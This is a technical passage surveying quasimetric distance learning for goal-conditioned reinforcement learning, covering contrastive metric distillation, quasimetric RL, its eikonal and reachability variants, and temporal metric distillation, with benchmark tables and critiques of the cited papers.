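Kang and colleagues tested whether this matters for control. Their algorithm learns a value function from fixed recordings with one-step backups, and a two-level policy uses it to choose subgoals and then actions. They replaced LAN with IQE, MRN and the Hilbert head in turn, and varied the weight of a penalty on sudden changes in value between neighbouring states. The table gives each head's best success rate over three weights, with three runs for each.

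| Task | LAN | IQE | MRN | Hilbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze | 91% | 45% | 29% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 78% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 80% | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| Robot arm, one cube | 79% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers and locks | 87% | 26% | 31% | 14% |

The symmetric Hilbert head did at least as well as MRN in all three mazes, and about as well as IQE. Without the penalty, its lead was much larger, reaching 82% in the humanoid maze, compared with 44% for IQE and 51% for MRN, and 65% in the four-legged robot's maze, compared with 34% and 22%. In a maze, walking back usually takes about as long as walking there, so symmetry probably does little harm and leaves the network less to learn.

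The results for the robot arm are harder to interpret, because IQE and MRN did far worse than LAN even though they can represent direction. Kang and colleagues argue that enforcing the triangle inequality throughout training can hinder it, because the optimal distance obeys the inequality but the intermediate estimates of one-step learning need not.

The versions tested also differed in more than the head. In the IQE, MRN and Hilbert versions, both the state and the goal passed through a ten-number summary before reaching the head, whereas in LAN only the goal did. Ten numbers may be too few to describe a scene with several movable objects. This can't fully explain LAN's advantage, because LAN also did best on four datasets when Kang and colleagues used a single-level policy.

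Plots of the learned values in a maze show that an ordinary network gave high values to places just across a wall from the goal. All four distance-based heads reduced this error, including the symmetric one and LAN, so the benefit does not require a quasimetric.

### Euclidean distances in units of time

*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also measures the Euclidean distance between two separate encoders' outputs, but trains it to a fixed scale. If a recording first reaches goal g τ steps after (s, a), the target distance is −τ log γ. With γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away has a target distance of 0.2. A second loss pushes goals that the agent did not reach, and goals from other recordings, to a distance of at least 1, or about 1,000 steps, but nothing in the method enforces the triangle inequality.

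The resulting distances put states in roughly the right order, but they were several times larger than the number of steps remaining because the second loss stretched them. In a difficult maze for a four-legged robot, their rank correlation with the number of steps remaining was 0.93. Without the two losses, the correlation was negative. In another maze, where the goal lay behind a wall, the distance followed travel time and hardly depended on the straight-line distance.

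Bohlinger and Peters have the policy follow predictions of when the agent will arrive at the goal and how long it will stay, instead of minimising this distance. The critic computes these predictions from the same vectors as the distance. The distance's time targets come only from successful attempts, so they don't reflect how often an action succeeds. If one action reaches the goal in 200 steps on 90% of attempts and another does so on 10%, both have a target of 0.2, whereas their successor distances would be 0.31 and 2.50. Averaged over training in the difficult maze, the agent that followed the predictions spent 682 of every 1,000 steps at the goal, compared with 70 for an agent that followed the distance directly.

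The time labels themselves contributed little to that score. Shuffling them among the training examples lowered it only to 674, and removing both losses lowered it to 647. The losses helped a weaker method more. When Bohlinger and Peters added them to Survival Reinforcement Learning, an earlier algorithm that predicts arrival times, its score in the same maze rose from 143 to 335. But on a humanoid walking task, three of the four runs with the added losses failed to learn.

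## How does contrastive metric distillation train such a distance?

Contrastive metric distillation (CMD) trains a quasimetric network with a contrastive loss. Myers and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Temporal Distances*, in two versions. The one-step version, CMD-1, builds the quasimetric into the critic. The two-step version, CMD-2, first trains an ordinary inner-product critic, then fits a quasimetric network to it. Both versions use the repaired MRN head and train without one-step backups.

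This step would be unnecessary with a perfect critic, because subtracting the self-score already gives the successor distance. But a trained critic makes errors, especially for pairs of states that never occur in the same recording. A quasimetric network rules out errors that break the triangle inequality.

### Training the distance directly

CMD-1 writes the critic as the difference between two learned functions:

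f(s, a, g) = c(g) − d((s, a), g).

Here d is the quasimetric network and c is an ordinary network that sees only the goal. The symmetrised InfoNCE loss trains the whole expression towards the usual log ratio, which splits into the same two parts:

log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)] = log [p(g | g) / p(g)] − log [p(g | g) / p(g | s, a)].

c learns the goal's score against itself, which depends only on g, plus the loss's one free constant. The rest of the critic's score is the successor distance. In the earlier example where the agent never leaves C, the critic's score from A to C is −0.115, which is 0.148 for c minus a distance of 0.263.

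Without c, the critic could never give a positive score, because a distance is never negative. But a perfect critic gives a positive score to any goal that is more likely than average from the current state. The function c matters only for the forward loss, because it cancels in the backward one.

Each training round draws a batch of 256 positive pairs, along with the action recorded at each later state. CMD-1 adjusts d and c to reduce the loss on this batch, then adjusts the policy towards actions with a smaller distance to the goal.

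After training, CMD-1 discards c and keeps d. Myers and colleagues prove that d is the successor distance if the networks are flexible enough and the fit is exact.

### Shuffling the actions at the goal

The MRN head compares two inputs of the same kind. Since the starting point is a state-action pair, the goal must also be paired with an action, so the network computes d((s, a), (g, a′)). The true successor distance does not depend on a′ when s and g are different states, but a network trained on the recorded a′ may still learn to depend on it.

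If a single Markov policy β produced the data, the action a′ at the goal g doesn't affect the contrastive ratio. The probability of finding g and a′ together is β(a′ | g) · p(g | s, a), and β(a′ | g) cancels. When the data comes from several policies, however, a′ gives information about which policy was acting, and therefore about where the agent came from. Myers and colleagues remove this information by replacing each a′ with a random action from the data.

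The shuffle also makes stitching possible. Suppose some recordings arrive at a waypoint w and stop there, while others start at w and move right. One leg of the journey ends at (w, stop) and the next begins at (w, right). The network treats these as different points, so the triangle inequality can't combine the distances of the two legs. With shuffled actions, training pulls the distance to (w, right) towards the distance to (w, stop), so the two legs can be combined.

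### Fitting a distance to a finished critic

CMD-2 suits cases where someone has already trained contrastive features. It starts with the inner-product critic φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) and forms the difference

δ(s, a, g) = (φ(g, a) − φ(s, a))ᵀψ(g),

which is the self-score minus the score. It then trains a separate quasimetric network d with two one-sided penalties:

- **Every pairing in the batch:** minimise the sum of max(0, δ − d)², which penalises distances that are shorter than δ.
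- **True pairs only:** keep the sum of max(0, d − δ)² below a small margin ε², so that a goal the agent really reached is not much farther away than δ.

A Lagrange multiplier λ weights the constraint on true pairs. It grows while the violation exceeds ε² and shrinks when the violation is below ε². Most pairings in a batch are random, so the network assigns a large distance to a goal unless the recordings connect it to the start. Myers and colleagues intended the distance to be conservative about which goals the agent can reach.

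The formula for δ is flawed because it scores the goal against itself using the same first action a being considered at s, so the self-score can vary with the action. Suppose two actions both lead from s to g in one step but, when taken at g, one stays there and the other leaves permanently. If the behaviour policy picks each action half the time and γ = 0.9, both actions at s have a successor distance of 0.105, but the formula gives 0.477 for the action that stays and −0.492 for the action that leaves.

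Myers and colleagues refer to an appendix to justify ignoring this action, but the argument there concerns the action attached to the goal, not the first action of the journey. In a robot task the error is probably small, because one action barely moves the robot.

### Stitching A to B and B to C

In the earlier pooled recordings of X, Y and Z, here called states A, B and C, some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, so none contain C after A. The contrastive loss therefore treats (A, C) only as a negative pair and pushes the two states apart without limit. An inner-product critic allows this, but in a quasimetric network d(A, C) can't exceed d(A, B) + d(B, C). The two distances in that sum stay finite because an infinite distance would assign zero probability to a pair that occurs in the recordings, which would make the loss infinite.

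The loss pushes d(A, C) up until it meets this cap, so the result is the length of the shortest chain of known pieces. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to path relaxation, the basic step of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm:

d(s, g) ← min over w of [d(s, w) + d(w, g)].

A distance is a quasimetric exactly when this step leaves it unchanged. In a small navigation task, average travel times between states were measured from short recordings, and the step was repeated until the values stopped changing. An agent that followed the resulting distances reached far goals almost as reliably as near ones.

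Because of the cap, pushing A and C apart also lengthens the pieces between them. The table shows this effect for the backward loss with a very large batch, where it is easy to calculate. It uses the numbers from the earlier example and assumes that training pairs start equally often at A, B and C.

| Journey | Log ratio in the data | Best quasimetric fit | Agent that switches behaviour at B |
|---|---|---|---|
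| A to B | −0.492 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| B to C | 0.799 | 1.440 | 0.105 |
| A to C | infinite | 1.546 | 0.211 |

The quasimetric makes C reachable from A, which the raw data do not, but it overstates the distance. At 0.105 per step, 1.546 corresponds to almost 15 steps, while the journey takes two. Part of the excess comes from the recordings that stay at B, which already raise the log ratio from B to C to 0.799. The rest comes from the loss, which can increase the distance from A to C only by increasing the distances along the route between them.

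The learned distance therefore reflects the behaviour policy. If recorded agents took the wrong turn at a fork nine times out of ten, those failures affect the training target for every state before the fork, even though a better agent would never take that turn. Myers and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that Monte Carlo methods nevertheless often beat Q-learning, so it is unclear whether learning the wrong policy's distance does more harm than the errors Q-learning compounds over many backups.

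### Turning the distance into a policy

Choosing the action with the smallest distance is risky when the agent learns only from fixed recordings, because the network may give a falsely small distance to an action that nobody tried. CMD therefore adds a behaviour-cloning term, which rewards the policy for imitating the recorded actions. For states i and goals j in a batch, the loss is the sum of

d((sᵢ, â), gⱼ) − log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, gᵢ),

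where â is the action that the policy chooses at sᵢ for the goal gⱼ. The distance term covers every combination of state and goal, including goals from other recordings. The imitation term uses only true pairs, in which the recorded action aᵢ really did come before gᵢ.

*Learning Temporal Distances* prints a plus sign before the logarithm, which would train the policy to avoid the recorded actions. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* prints the correct minus sign and includes a weight on the imitation term, tuned for each environment.

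Myers and colleagues also use advantage-weighted regression, which only ever imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that the learned distance favours.

### A navigation task that requires stitching

Myers and colleagues first tested CMD on a flat two-dimensional map. They collected four types of trajectory, each running in only one direction, so some journeys required joining pieces of different types. They then tested the learned distance by starting at one point and repeatedly moving to the nearby point with the smallest distance to the goal. The resulting paths joined pieces of different types and followed the direction of the collected trajectories.

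They then trained policies from the same fixed data and sent them to random goals. CMD reached about 80% of the goals, while the best earlier method reached about 50%. The comparison included four other methods:

- **Contrastive RL** used the same contrastive features without the quasimetric network.
- **Quasimetric RL** used a quasimetric network but trained it without a contrastive loss.
- **DDPG**, a form of Q-learning, received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal.
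- **Behavioural cloning** imitated the recorded actions.

All the methods compared, except behavioural cloning, extracted their policies by the same advantage-weighted method, so CMD's lead over contrastive RL must come from distilling the features into a quasimetric. Myers and colleagues attribute CMD's lead over quasimetric RL to a distance that remains well defined when outcomes are random. This explanation is harder to establish because the two methods also use entirely different losses.

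### AntMaze

The larger test used six AntMaze datasets from mazes of three sizes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

| Recordings | CMD-1 | CMD-2 | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | Behavioural cloning | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 90.3 | 97.0 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 87.5 |
| umaze-diverse | 90.3 | 90.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 62.2 |
| medium-play | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 | 58.1 | 71.2 |
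| medium-diverse | 83.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| large-play | 68.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 | 32.4 | 39.6 |
| large-diverse | 74.5 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 | 36.9 | 47.5 |

CMD-1 beat contrastive RL on all six sets. Its lead was about 20 percentage points in the large mazes, where long routes make stitching most useful, and 5 to 13 points elsewhere. CMD-2 is the closer comparison because it starts from the same kind of critic as contrastive RL and adds only the distillation. It beat contrastive RL by about 10 points in the large mazes and by more in the small ones, but showed no gain in the medium ones. CMD-1 also replaces the inner product with a distance, so we can't attribute its larger lead to the triangle inequality alone.

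Myers and colleagues compared only small networks, with four layers of 512 units, and describe CMD as competitive for its number of parameters. It is therefore unclear whether the lead would hold in larger networks, which narrowed the differences between methods in the box-moving experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues. Each score is also the best a method achieved during 500,000 training steps, which favors methods whose performance fluctuates.

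The contrastive RL scores in the two large mazes are identical to those Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2022. They probably come from that paper rather than new runs, which would make the comparison less controlled than it looks. Myers and colleagues later ran CMD on OGBench, a harder benchmark, where it beat contrastive RL on most of the stitching tasks.

### Separating the loss from the network

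Myers, Ji and Eysenbach came closer to isolating the network's effect. They trained agents on short trajectories in a simple navigation task and measured how much of its success rate each agent kept when the goal was twice as far away. CMD-1, trained with only the backward loss, kept about 80%. Contrastive RL with a Euclidean distance between separate state and goal encoders kept about 50%. One version of it used the same backward loss, so it differed from CMD-1 mainly in the head. An ordinary multilayer critic kept less than the Euclidean one. So much of the benefit came from using a distance at all, even one that can violate the triangle inequality, and the quasimetric added a further benefit.

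Giving the agents intermediate waypoints to aim for helped CMD-1 least, as expected if its network already joins short routes into longer ones.

The method also outperformed contrastive RL in a winding maze for the four-legged robot and on a simulated humanoid, when trained on goals up to 10 metres away and tested on goals up to 50 metres away. But in the open-field test with the four-legged robot, every method became less reliable as the goals got farther away. The theory behind these experiments also requires the agent to be reliable over short distances everywhere in the environment, because the triangle inequality can combine known distances but can't fill in those missing from the data.

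## How does quasimetric reinforcement learning find shortest paths without contrastive learning?

Contrastive metric distillation learns longer distances when the recordings contain wrong turns. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which Wang and colleagues built on their equivalence between quasimetrics and optimal costs, uses the recordings only to learn which single steps are possible and the cost of each. It then finds the sequence of steps with the lowest total cost. QRL assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, so its distances can be too short when outcomes are random.

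### Pulling states apart

QRL trains a quasimetric network d to solve one constrained problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ cost of the step, for every recorded step from s to s′.

In most benchmarks each step costs 1, so the solution counts steps.

Wang and colleagues compare quasimetric reinforcement learning to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and the gap between the objects then equals its length. The constraint on single steps keeps the links from stretching. Unlike a real link, a recorded step limits the distance in only one direction.

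The proof that the learned distance is the shortest-path cost has two parts. First, the triangle inequality limits d(s, g) to the total cost of any recorded path from s to g, including the cheapest one. Second, the shortest-path cost is itself a quasimetric that satisfies every constraint, so all pairs can reach their upper limits at once. Training maximises the average distance over sampled pairs, and any distance that falls below the shortest-path cost for some of those pairs has a lower average.

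In the earlier pooled recordings, which go from A to B or from B to C, CMD's best fit put C almost 15 steps from A. QRL correctly gives one step from A to B, one from B to C and two from A to C. Recordings of agents staying at B have no effect, because the distance from B to itself is already zero. But no agent travels from C to A, so nothing limits that distance and the objective pushes it towards infinity.

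The same problem has a long history in operations research. Manne in 1960 and Denardo in 1970 wrote dynamic programming as a linear program that maximises the values of all states under one inequality per state and action. Covering every goal takes one inequality for each combination of state, action and goal. A world with 25,600 states and three actions would need almost two billion inequalities, but a quasimetric network leaves only the 76,800 that constrain single steps. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* points out that, with finitely many states and unit costs, the problem is the standard all-pairs shortest-path problem, which the Floyd–Warshall algorithm solves exactly. Neural networks are needed only when there are too many states to list.

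### What the theorems guarantee

Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that quasimetrics and optimal goal-reaching costs are equivalent. To show that any quasimetric d is the optimal cost in some environment, they construct one in which the agent can jump from any state s to any state x at a cost of d(s, x). By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps has a lower total cost than the direct jump, so d is the optimal cost. A quasimetric network therefore excludes only functions that cannot be optimal costs in any environment, but the quasimetric property does not determine which environment a distance belongs to. The structure also exists only across goals, since for one fixed goal the optimal value can be any function of the state.

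By Theorem 2, the solution exactly equals the optimal cost for almost every sampled pair if the search runs over all quasimetrics, the dynamics are deterministic, and the data sufficiently cover the states and steps.

Theorem 3 allows for a real network and a small violation ε of each constraint. It requires a network that can approximate every quasimetric, and its formal version adds a compact state space and a continuous optimal cost. With unit costs, the learned distance is at most 1 + ε times the true one. The share of pairs for which it falls more than δ below that limit is at most

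(ε / δ) × the average true distance.

For example, with ε = 0.001 and an average distance of 50 steps, at most 1% of pairs fall more than five steps short. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.25 in their experiments, and the same calculation gives a limit of 250%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

"Sufficient coverage" is a strong assumption in a continuous space, because two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. Without a shared state, they form separate chains, and the objective would push their states infinitely far apart even where the two routes cross. In practice the network joins them because it gives similar vectors to similar states. QRL's ability to stitch recordings together therefore depends on this generalisation as well as on the triangle inequality.

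### From a distance to a policy

The implementation uses an IQE head and replaces the separate constraints with a single constraint that keeps the average squared violation below ε². As in CMD-2, a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight of the constraint during training. Because the constraint applies only to the average, the network can greatly overestimate the length of a rare step. If one recorded step in 10,000 accounted for the whole permitted violation, the network could put its two ends 26 steps apart instead of one. The learned distance could therefore miss a shortcut that agents seldom took.

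Pushing distances up without limit also makes training slow, so QRL maximises φ(d) instead of d, where φ flattens for large distances. With the usual settings, the push on a pair of states is about half its full strength at a distance of 500 steps and less than 1% at 1,000. Wang and colleagues describe φ as convex, but the formula they give is concave, as it must be to weaken the push at large distances. Any increasing φ leaves the ideal solution unchanged, because the shortest-path cost is the largest allowed distance for every pair.

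To choose actions, QRL trains a small model that predicts the next state's vector from the current vector and an action. If the predicted and actual vectors are within δ of each other in both directions, then by the triangle inequality their distances to any goal differ by at most δ. Training on single steps therefore limits the error for every goal, however distant. The policy then learns to pick actions whose predicted next state is closest to the goal.

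### MountainCar

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and gravity makes many journeys much easier in one direction than in the other. They divided position and velocity into a 160 × 160 grid so that they could calculate the true distances. The data consisted of about 200,000 steps taken by a policy that acted at random.

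They then sent each agent to nine different goals from all 25,600 starting states, with 200 steps per attempt. The agent succeeded if it reached the 13 × 13 block of cells around the goal. Scores depend on how quickly the agent arrives, and a perfect planner scores 100.

| Method | Score on nine goals | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric head | 85.5 | 3.7 |
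| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 73.3 | 0.8 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric head | 72.3 | 4.6 |
| Contrastive RL | 53.8 | 32.9 |
| Q-learning | 22.1 | 8.7 |

Replacing the quasimetric with a symmetric distance, which tests whether direction matters, lowered the score by 12 points. But on the original task, where the only goal is the top of the hill, the symmetric version did as well as QRL (96.1 against 95.9). That fits the theory, because with a single goal the network doesn't need accurate distances for the return journeys.

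QRL and contrastive RL with a quasimetric head use the same encoder and head but different objectives. The contrastive loss learns distances under the random policy that produced the data, while QRL's objective learns shortest-path distances. This is a likely cause of the 13-point gap between them, but other differences could also contribute. The contrastive agents trained for a fifth as many steps on batches a quarter of the size, and they chose actions with a trained policy network, while QRL took the action estimated to be best.

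Adding the quasimetric head to contrastive RL raised its score by 18.5 points, but this gain is uncertain because the results without the head varied widely. Their standard deviation over five runs was 32.9, so their average has a standard error of almost 15 points.

The largest gain in the table came from adding the quasimetric head to Q-learning, which raised its score from 22.1 to 85.5 and tied it with QRL. On this task, then, the quasimetric network accounts for far more of the improvement than the new objective does. Wang and colleagues reply that QRL learned the shape of the true distances much earlier in training and reproduced their finer details better.

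A perfect planner that used only the recorded steps scored 75.9. QRL scored higher, so its network must have been accurate on many unrecorded steps.

### Beyond the grid

Quasimetric Q-learning performed poorly on harder tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated Fetch robot arms, which reach for, push and slide objects, by adding quasimetric heads to DDPG, a form of Q-learning for continuous actions. With either IQE or MRN heads, DDPG was the slowest method to learn the simple reaching task and among the worst overall. Contrastive RL needed 4.9 times as many interactions as QRL to learn to push, and 2.7 times as many to learn to slide.

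Their explanation is that DDPG must estimate the value of its current, imperfect policy, and those values need not form a quasimetric. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' good results with MRN and DDPG on simulated robot arms and hands. Part of the conflict may arise because Wang and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, did not let DDPG use the task's reward function when it relabelled old attempts with new goals. DDPG counted a goal as reached only if the state matched it exactly, which makes successes much rarer.

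QRL's advantage over contrastive RL was clearest when the recorded agents had been pursuing other goals. In a set of two-dimensional mazes with fixed recordings, QRL averaged 163 on random goals, compared with 151 for contrastive RL (100 is the score of a hand-written controller). On one fixed goal that the recorded agents had not been pursuing, QRL averaged 142 and contrastive RL averaged 62.

But contrastive RL does better than QRL on robots with complicated bodies. *OGBench* (2024) tested both methods on a simulated humanoid whose state contains 69 numbers. In the medium maze, QRL reached the goal in 21% of attempts and contrastive RL in 60%. In the large maze, they reached it in 5% and 24%. HIQL, which uses one-step backups and a two-level policy, reached it in 89% of attempts in the medium maze and 49% in the large one. QRL's guarantee of finding the shortest path doesn't help much if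 the network can't fit the distances.

### Limiting the slope instead of the step

*Learning The Minimum Action Distance* extends QRL's constraints from neighbouring states to every pair of states in a recording. If a recording reaches one state at step i and another at a later step j, the distance from the first to the second can be at most j − i steps. These extra limits would be redundant for a perfect quasimetric, since they follow from the single-step limits. But a trained network's small violations can add up along a path, and a limit on the whole path constrains that total directly.

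Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the steps altogether. They start from the triangle inequality for a very short step of duration Δt, which costs Δt:

d(s, g) ≤ Δt + d(s′, g).

If the agent moves with velocity v, then d(s′, g) is approximately d(s, g) + ∇d · v Δt, where ∇d is the gradient of the distance with respect to the current state. Cancelling and dividing by Δt gives

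−∇d · v ≤ 1.

So no motion can reduce the distance d by more than one unit per unit of time, and the best motion reduces it by exactly one. This condition is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of optimal control. Giammarino and Qureshi assume isotropic dynamics, meaning the agent can move in every direction at speed 1. The best motion is then in the direction in which d decreases fastest, and the equation simplifies to the eikonal equation, ‖∇d‖ = 1.

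Like QRL, Eik-QRL trains the learned distance to push states and goals apart, and it penalises that distance wherever its slope differs from 1. It needs only sampled states and goals, not recorded transitions between them. In one test, after training on 100,000 random positions of a robot's gripper, it reached about 40% of its targets.

Giammarino and Qureshi prove that Eik-QRL approximately recovers the optimal cost, but only for isotropic motion within a convex region, where the optimal cost between two states is the straight-line distance. These conditions are restrictive. A wall that forces a detour makes the region non-convex, and a legged robot does not move isotropically through the space of its joint angles.

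For the four-legged robot in the giant maze, Eik-QRL succeeded in 8% of attempts, while QRL with the same kind of two-level policy succeeded in 23%. In the large maze, the success rates were 74% and 85%. In the giant point-mass maze, Eik-QRL collided with walls in 18% of time steps, compared with 60% for the original QRL. Most of that improvement came from the two-level policy, since QRL with such a policy collided in only 20% of time steps.

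The hierarchical version, Eik-HiQRL, applies the slope constraint where the assumption is more plausible, in a quasimetric network that takes only the robot's position in the maze as input. A high-level policy uses the resulting distance to choose subgoals. A separate value network, trained with one-step backups, guides the joints towards each subgoal.

In the giant humanoid maze with short recordings that the agent must stitch together, QRL never succeeded. Eik-HiQRL had a 69% success rate, and the same hierarchy with QRL's original step constraint had 40%. In the corresponding large maze, however, the step constraint did slightly better (67% against 63%), and in the medium mazes there was little difference between the two constraints. Most of the gain came from the hierarchy and the smaller input, and Eik-HiQRL's slope constraint helped mainly on the longest routes.

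Robot-arm tasks remained difficult for Eik-HiQRL, which succeeded in 12% of attempts to move a single cube, compared with 31% for HIQL and 32% for contrastive RL. Giammarino and Qureshi attribute this to contact. The true distance changes abruptly when the gripper grasps or releases the cube, but a constraint on slopes relies on distance changing smoothly.

### Constraints from what the agent can reach

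Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) argue in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* that both kinds of constraint leave the geometry underdetermined. QRL limits the distance only along the steps in its sample, so the network must extrapolate how the distance changes along every other possible motion. Eik-HiQRL constrains the slope everywhere, but it assumes an agent that moves equally well in all directions, and nothing in its objective indicates where the walls are.

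Their example is a vehicle that can turn and drive forwards or backwards but cannot slide sideways. If it turns slightly, drives forward, turns back and reverses, spending 0.1 units of time on each step, it ends up facing its original direction, 0.01 units to the side of where it started. A shorter manoeuvre moves it disproportionately less, so its average sideways speed approaches zero as the duration shrinks. A constraint based on instantaneous motion therefore doesn't limit the distance's sideways slope at that point, whereas one based on the whole manoeuvre does.

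Their method, ReQRL, considers every displacement δ that the agent could achieve within a fixed time τ, and requires the best of them to bring the goal closer by exactly τ:

max over reachable δ of [−∇d(s, g) · δ] = τ.

The target is still the same as QRL's. Yamada and colleagues prove that the optimal cost is the largest quasimetric in which, for any time τ, every state reachable within τ is at most τ away. The slope equation approximates this, because it assumes that distance changes linearly over the whole displacement.

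ReQRL estimates the reachable displacements by fitting a linear model with a constant term to the recorded steps and running it forward for k steps, where k is 1 for a point mass, 12 for the four-legged robot and 48 for the humanoid. It finds the walls by marking which parts of the maze the recordings visited. Near the edge of that area, it penalises any distance that decreases in the outward direction, which discourages the agent from heading for a goal through a wall. This penalty is a simplified form that is exact only for isotropic motion.

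The table shows success rates from their experiments. GAS is a strong method that plans over a graph of key states and doesn't use a quasimetric network.

| Maze and recordings | QRL | Eik-HiQRL | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant, short pieces | 59% | 60% | 81% | 71% |
| Four-legged robot, giant, long journeys | 0% | 56% | 77% | 47% |
| Four-legged robot, large, noisy exploration | 0% | 9% | 83% | 92% |
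| Humanoid, large, short pieces | 3% | 63% | 89% | 82% |
| Humanoid, giant, short pieces | 0% | 66% | 79% | 83% |
| Car, giant, long journeys | 1% | 13% | 60% | 40% |

The car mazes are the closest test of the argument because a car can't move sideways. ReQRL beat every other method in all six, and its largest lead over Eik-HiQRL was on the noisy exploration data. Those recordings contain few purposeful journeys, but they still show how the robot moves and where the walls are.

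These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't separate the gain from using reachable displacements from the gain from accounting for walls. ReQRL also gives its low-level policy plain coordinates as subgoals, while Eik-HiQRL uses a learned summary. Yamada and colleagues tuned the weights of ReQRL's two penalties for each maze size and type of recording. The wall-contact figures give mixed support to the boundary penalty. In the giant humanoid maze with short pieces, ReQRL's agent touched a wall in 7% of time steps, compared with 13% for Eik-HiQRL and 27% for QRL. In the giant point-mass maze with short pieces, the figure was 22% for ReQRL and 14% for Eik-HiQRL.

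Like QRL, ReQRL relies on deterministic dynamics and on recordings that cover the relevant states. It also depends on its linear model, which may miss nonlinear effects. ReQRL scored slightly higher than Eik-HiQRL on tasks where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball (65% against 61% in an open arena), but it was not tested on any of the robot-arm tasks where Eik-HiQRL struggled.

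## How can distances learned from mediocre behaviour be turned into optimal ones?

QRL finds shortest paths but assumes that every action has a fixed result. Contrastive methods allow random outcomes, but they learn the distances of the agent that collected the data. Temporal metric distillation (TMD), which Myers and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from a contrastive distance and adds constraints that move it towards the distance of an optimal agent.

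### Why the triangle inequality is not enough

Adding a choice of actions to the earlier four-state example shows how the behaviour policy's mistakes affect a contrastive distance. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In either state, it can choose "right", which leads to state 4, where it stays, or "wrong", which leads to a dead end. The behaviour policy chooses "right" one time in ten.

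At γ = 0.9, the recorded agent's E[γᵀ] from state 2 to state 4 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which gives a distance of 2.408. For an agent that always chose "right", the distance would be 0.105.

Distances longer than the optimal ones can still satisfy the triangle inequality. The successor distance of any fixed Markov policy is a quasimetric, however bad the policy, so a quasimetric network can reproduce the recorded agent's distances exactly. The network's structure corrects only distances that break the inequality, such as the infinite ones between states that never appear in the same recording. Yamada and colleagues write that quasimetric structure links costs across states but doesn't specify which local moves are possible.

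### Making the choice of action free

TMD measures distances to and from state–action pairs as well as states. For the recorded agent, the distance from state 2 to the pair (2, right) is −log 0.1 = 2.303, because the agent picks right in state 2 one time in ten. The distance from that pair to state 4 is 0.105, so the total distance from state 2 to state 4 is 2.408. Almost all of it comes from the agent's poor choices.

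An optimal agent can take any action it likes, so TMD sets this part of the distance to zero:

d(s, (s, a)) = 0 for every state s and action a.

Myers and colleagues call this condition action invariance. Combined with the triangle inequality, it gives

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, (s, a)) + d((s, a), g) = d((s, a), g).

This holds for every action, including the best one, so the state can be no farther from the goal than its best action is. Q-learning reaches the same result by taking the maximum of Q over actions. When actions are continuous, a second network has to approximate that maximum, and *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes fitting a value to the maximum as the step that most often destabilises training. TMD needs no explicit maximum, but if it underestimates the distance for one action, the state's distance will still be too short.

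State 2 is now at the correct distance of 0.105 from state 4, but state 1 is not. As before, the route through state 2 limits its distance only to 0.904, while the optimal distance is 0.211. TMD closes the gap with a one-step backup:

d((s, a), g) = −log E[e^(−d(s′, g))] − log γ,

where the expectation averages over the possible next states s′. Since e^(−d) equals E[γᵀ], this multiplies the average of the next states' values by γ. The recordings supply samples of s′, and the backup does not have to search for the best action there, because action invariance and the triangle inequality have already done that work.

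One round of the idealised algorithm sets every d(s, (s, a)) to zero, applies the backup, and then repeats path relaxation until the triangle inequality holds everywhere.

| | State 2 to state 4 | State 1 to state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent | 2.408 | 2.513 |
| After one round | 0.105 | 0.904 |
| After two rounds | 0.105 | 0.211 |

The recorded agent's distances already satisfy the backup and the triangle inequality, but they do not satisfy action invariance. Enforcing action invariance corrects the distances at some states, and the other two conditions then spread the correction to the rest.

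### The convergence theorem

According to Theorem 3 of the TMD paper, these rounds converge to the optimal successor distance for every pair of points. The starting distance can come from any policy that visits every state and tries every action there (full coverage). Unlike QRL's guarantee, the theorem holds when transitions are random.

The proof bounds the distance from both sides. The starting distance is never below the optimal one, because no policy does better than the optimal policy, and none of the three steps can take it below. A distance that satisfies all three conditions also gives each action at least the value of moving one step and then acting optimally. Only the optimal distance satisfies both bounds. The printed proof has the second inequality backwards, but the theorem holds once this is corrected. The theorem gives no convergence rate because the combined step is not a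 contraction, the property usually used to establish one.

The algorithm must start from distances above the optimum because the three conditions also allow useless solutions. For example, a distance that puts all states at zero from one another and every state–action pair at 0.105 from every state satisfies all three at γ = 0.9, but contains no information about how to reach anything. Starting from the contrastive distance keeps the algorithm away from such solutions.

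### From conditions to training losses

In practice TMD trains a quasimetric network on three losses at once:

- **Contrastive loss.** The critic is −d((s, a), g), trained with the backward InfoNCE loss. It doesn't need CMD's extra function c(g).
- **Action invariance.** The network minimises d(s, (s, a)) for every state and action in the batch, including actions that the recorded agent took in other states.
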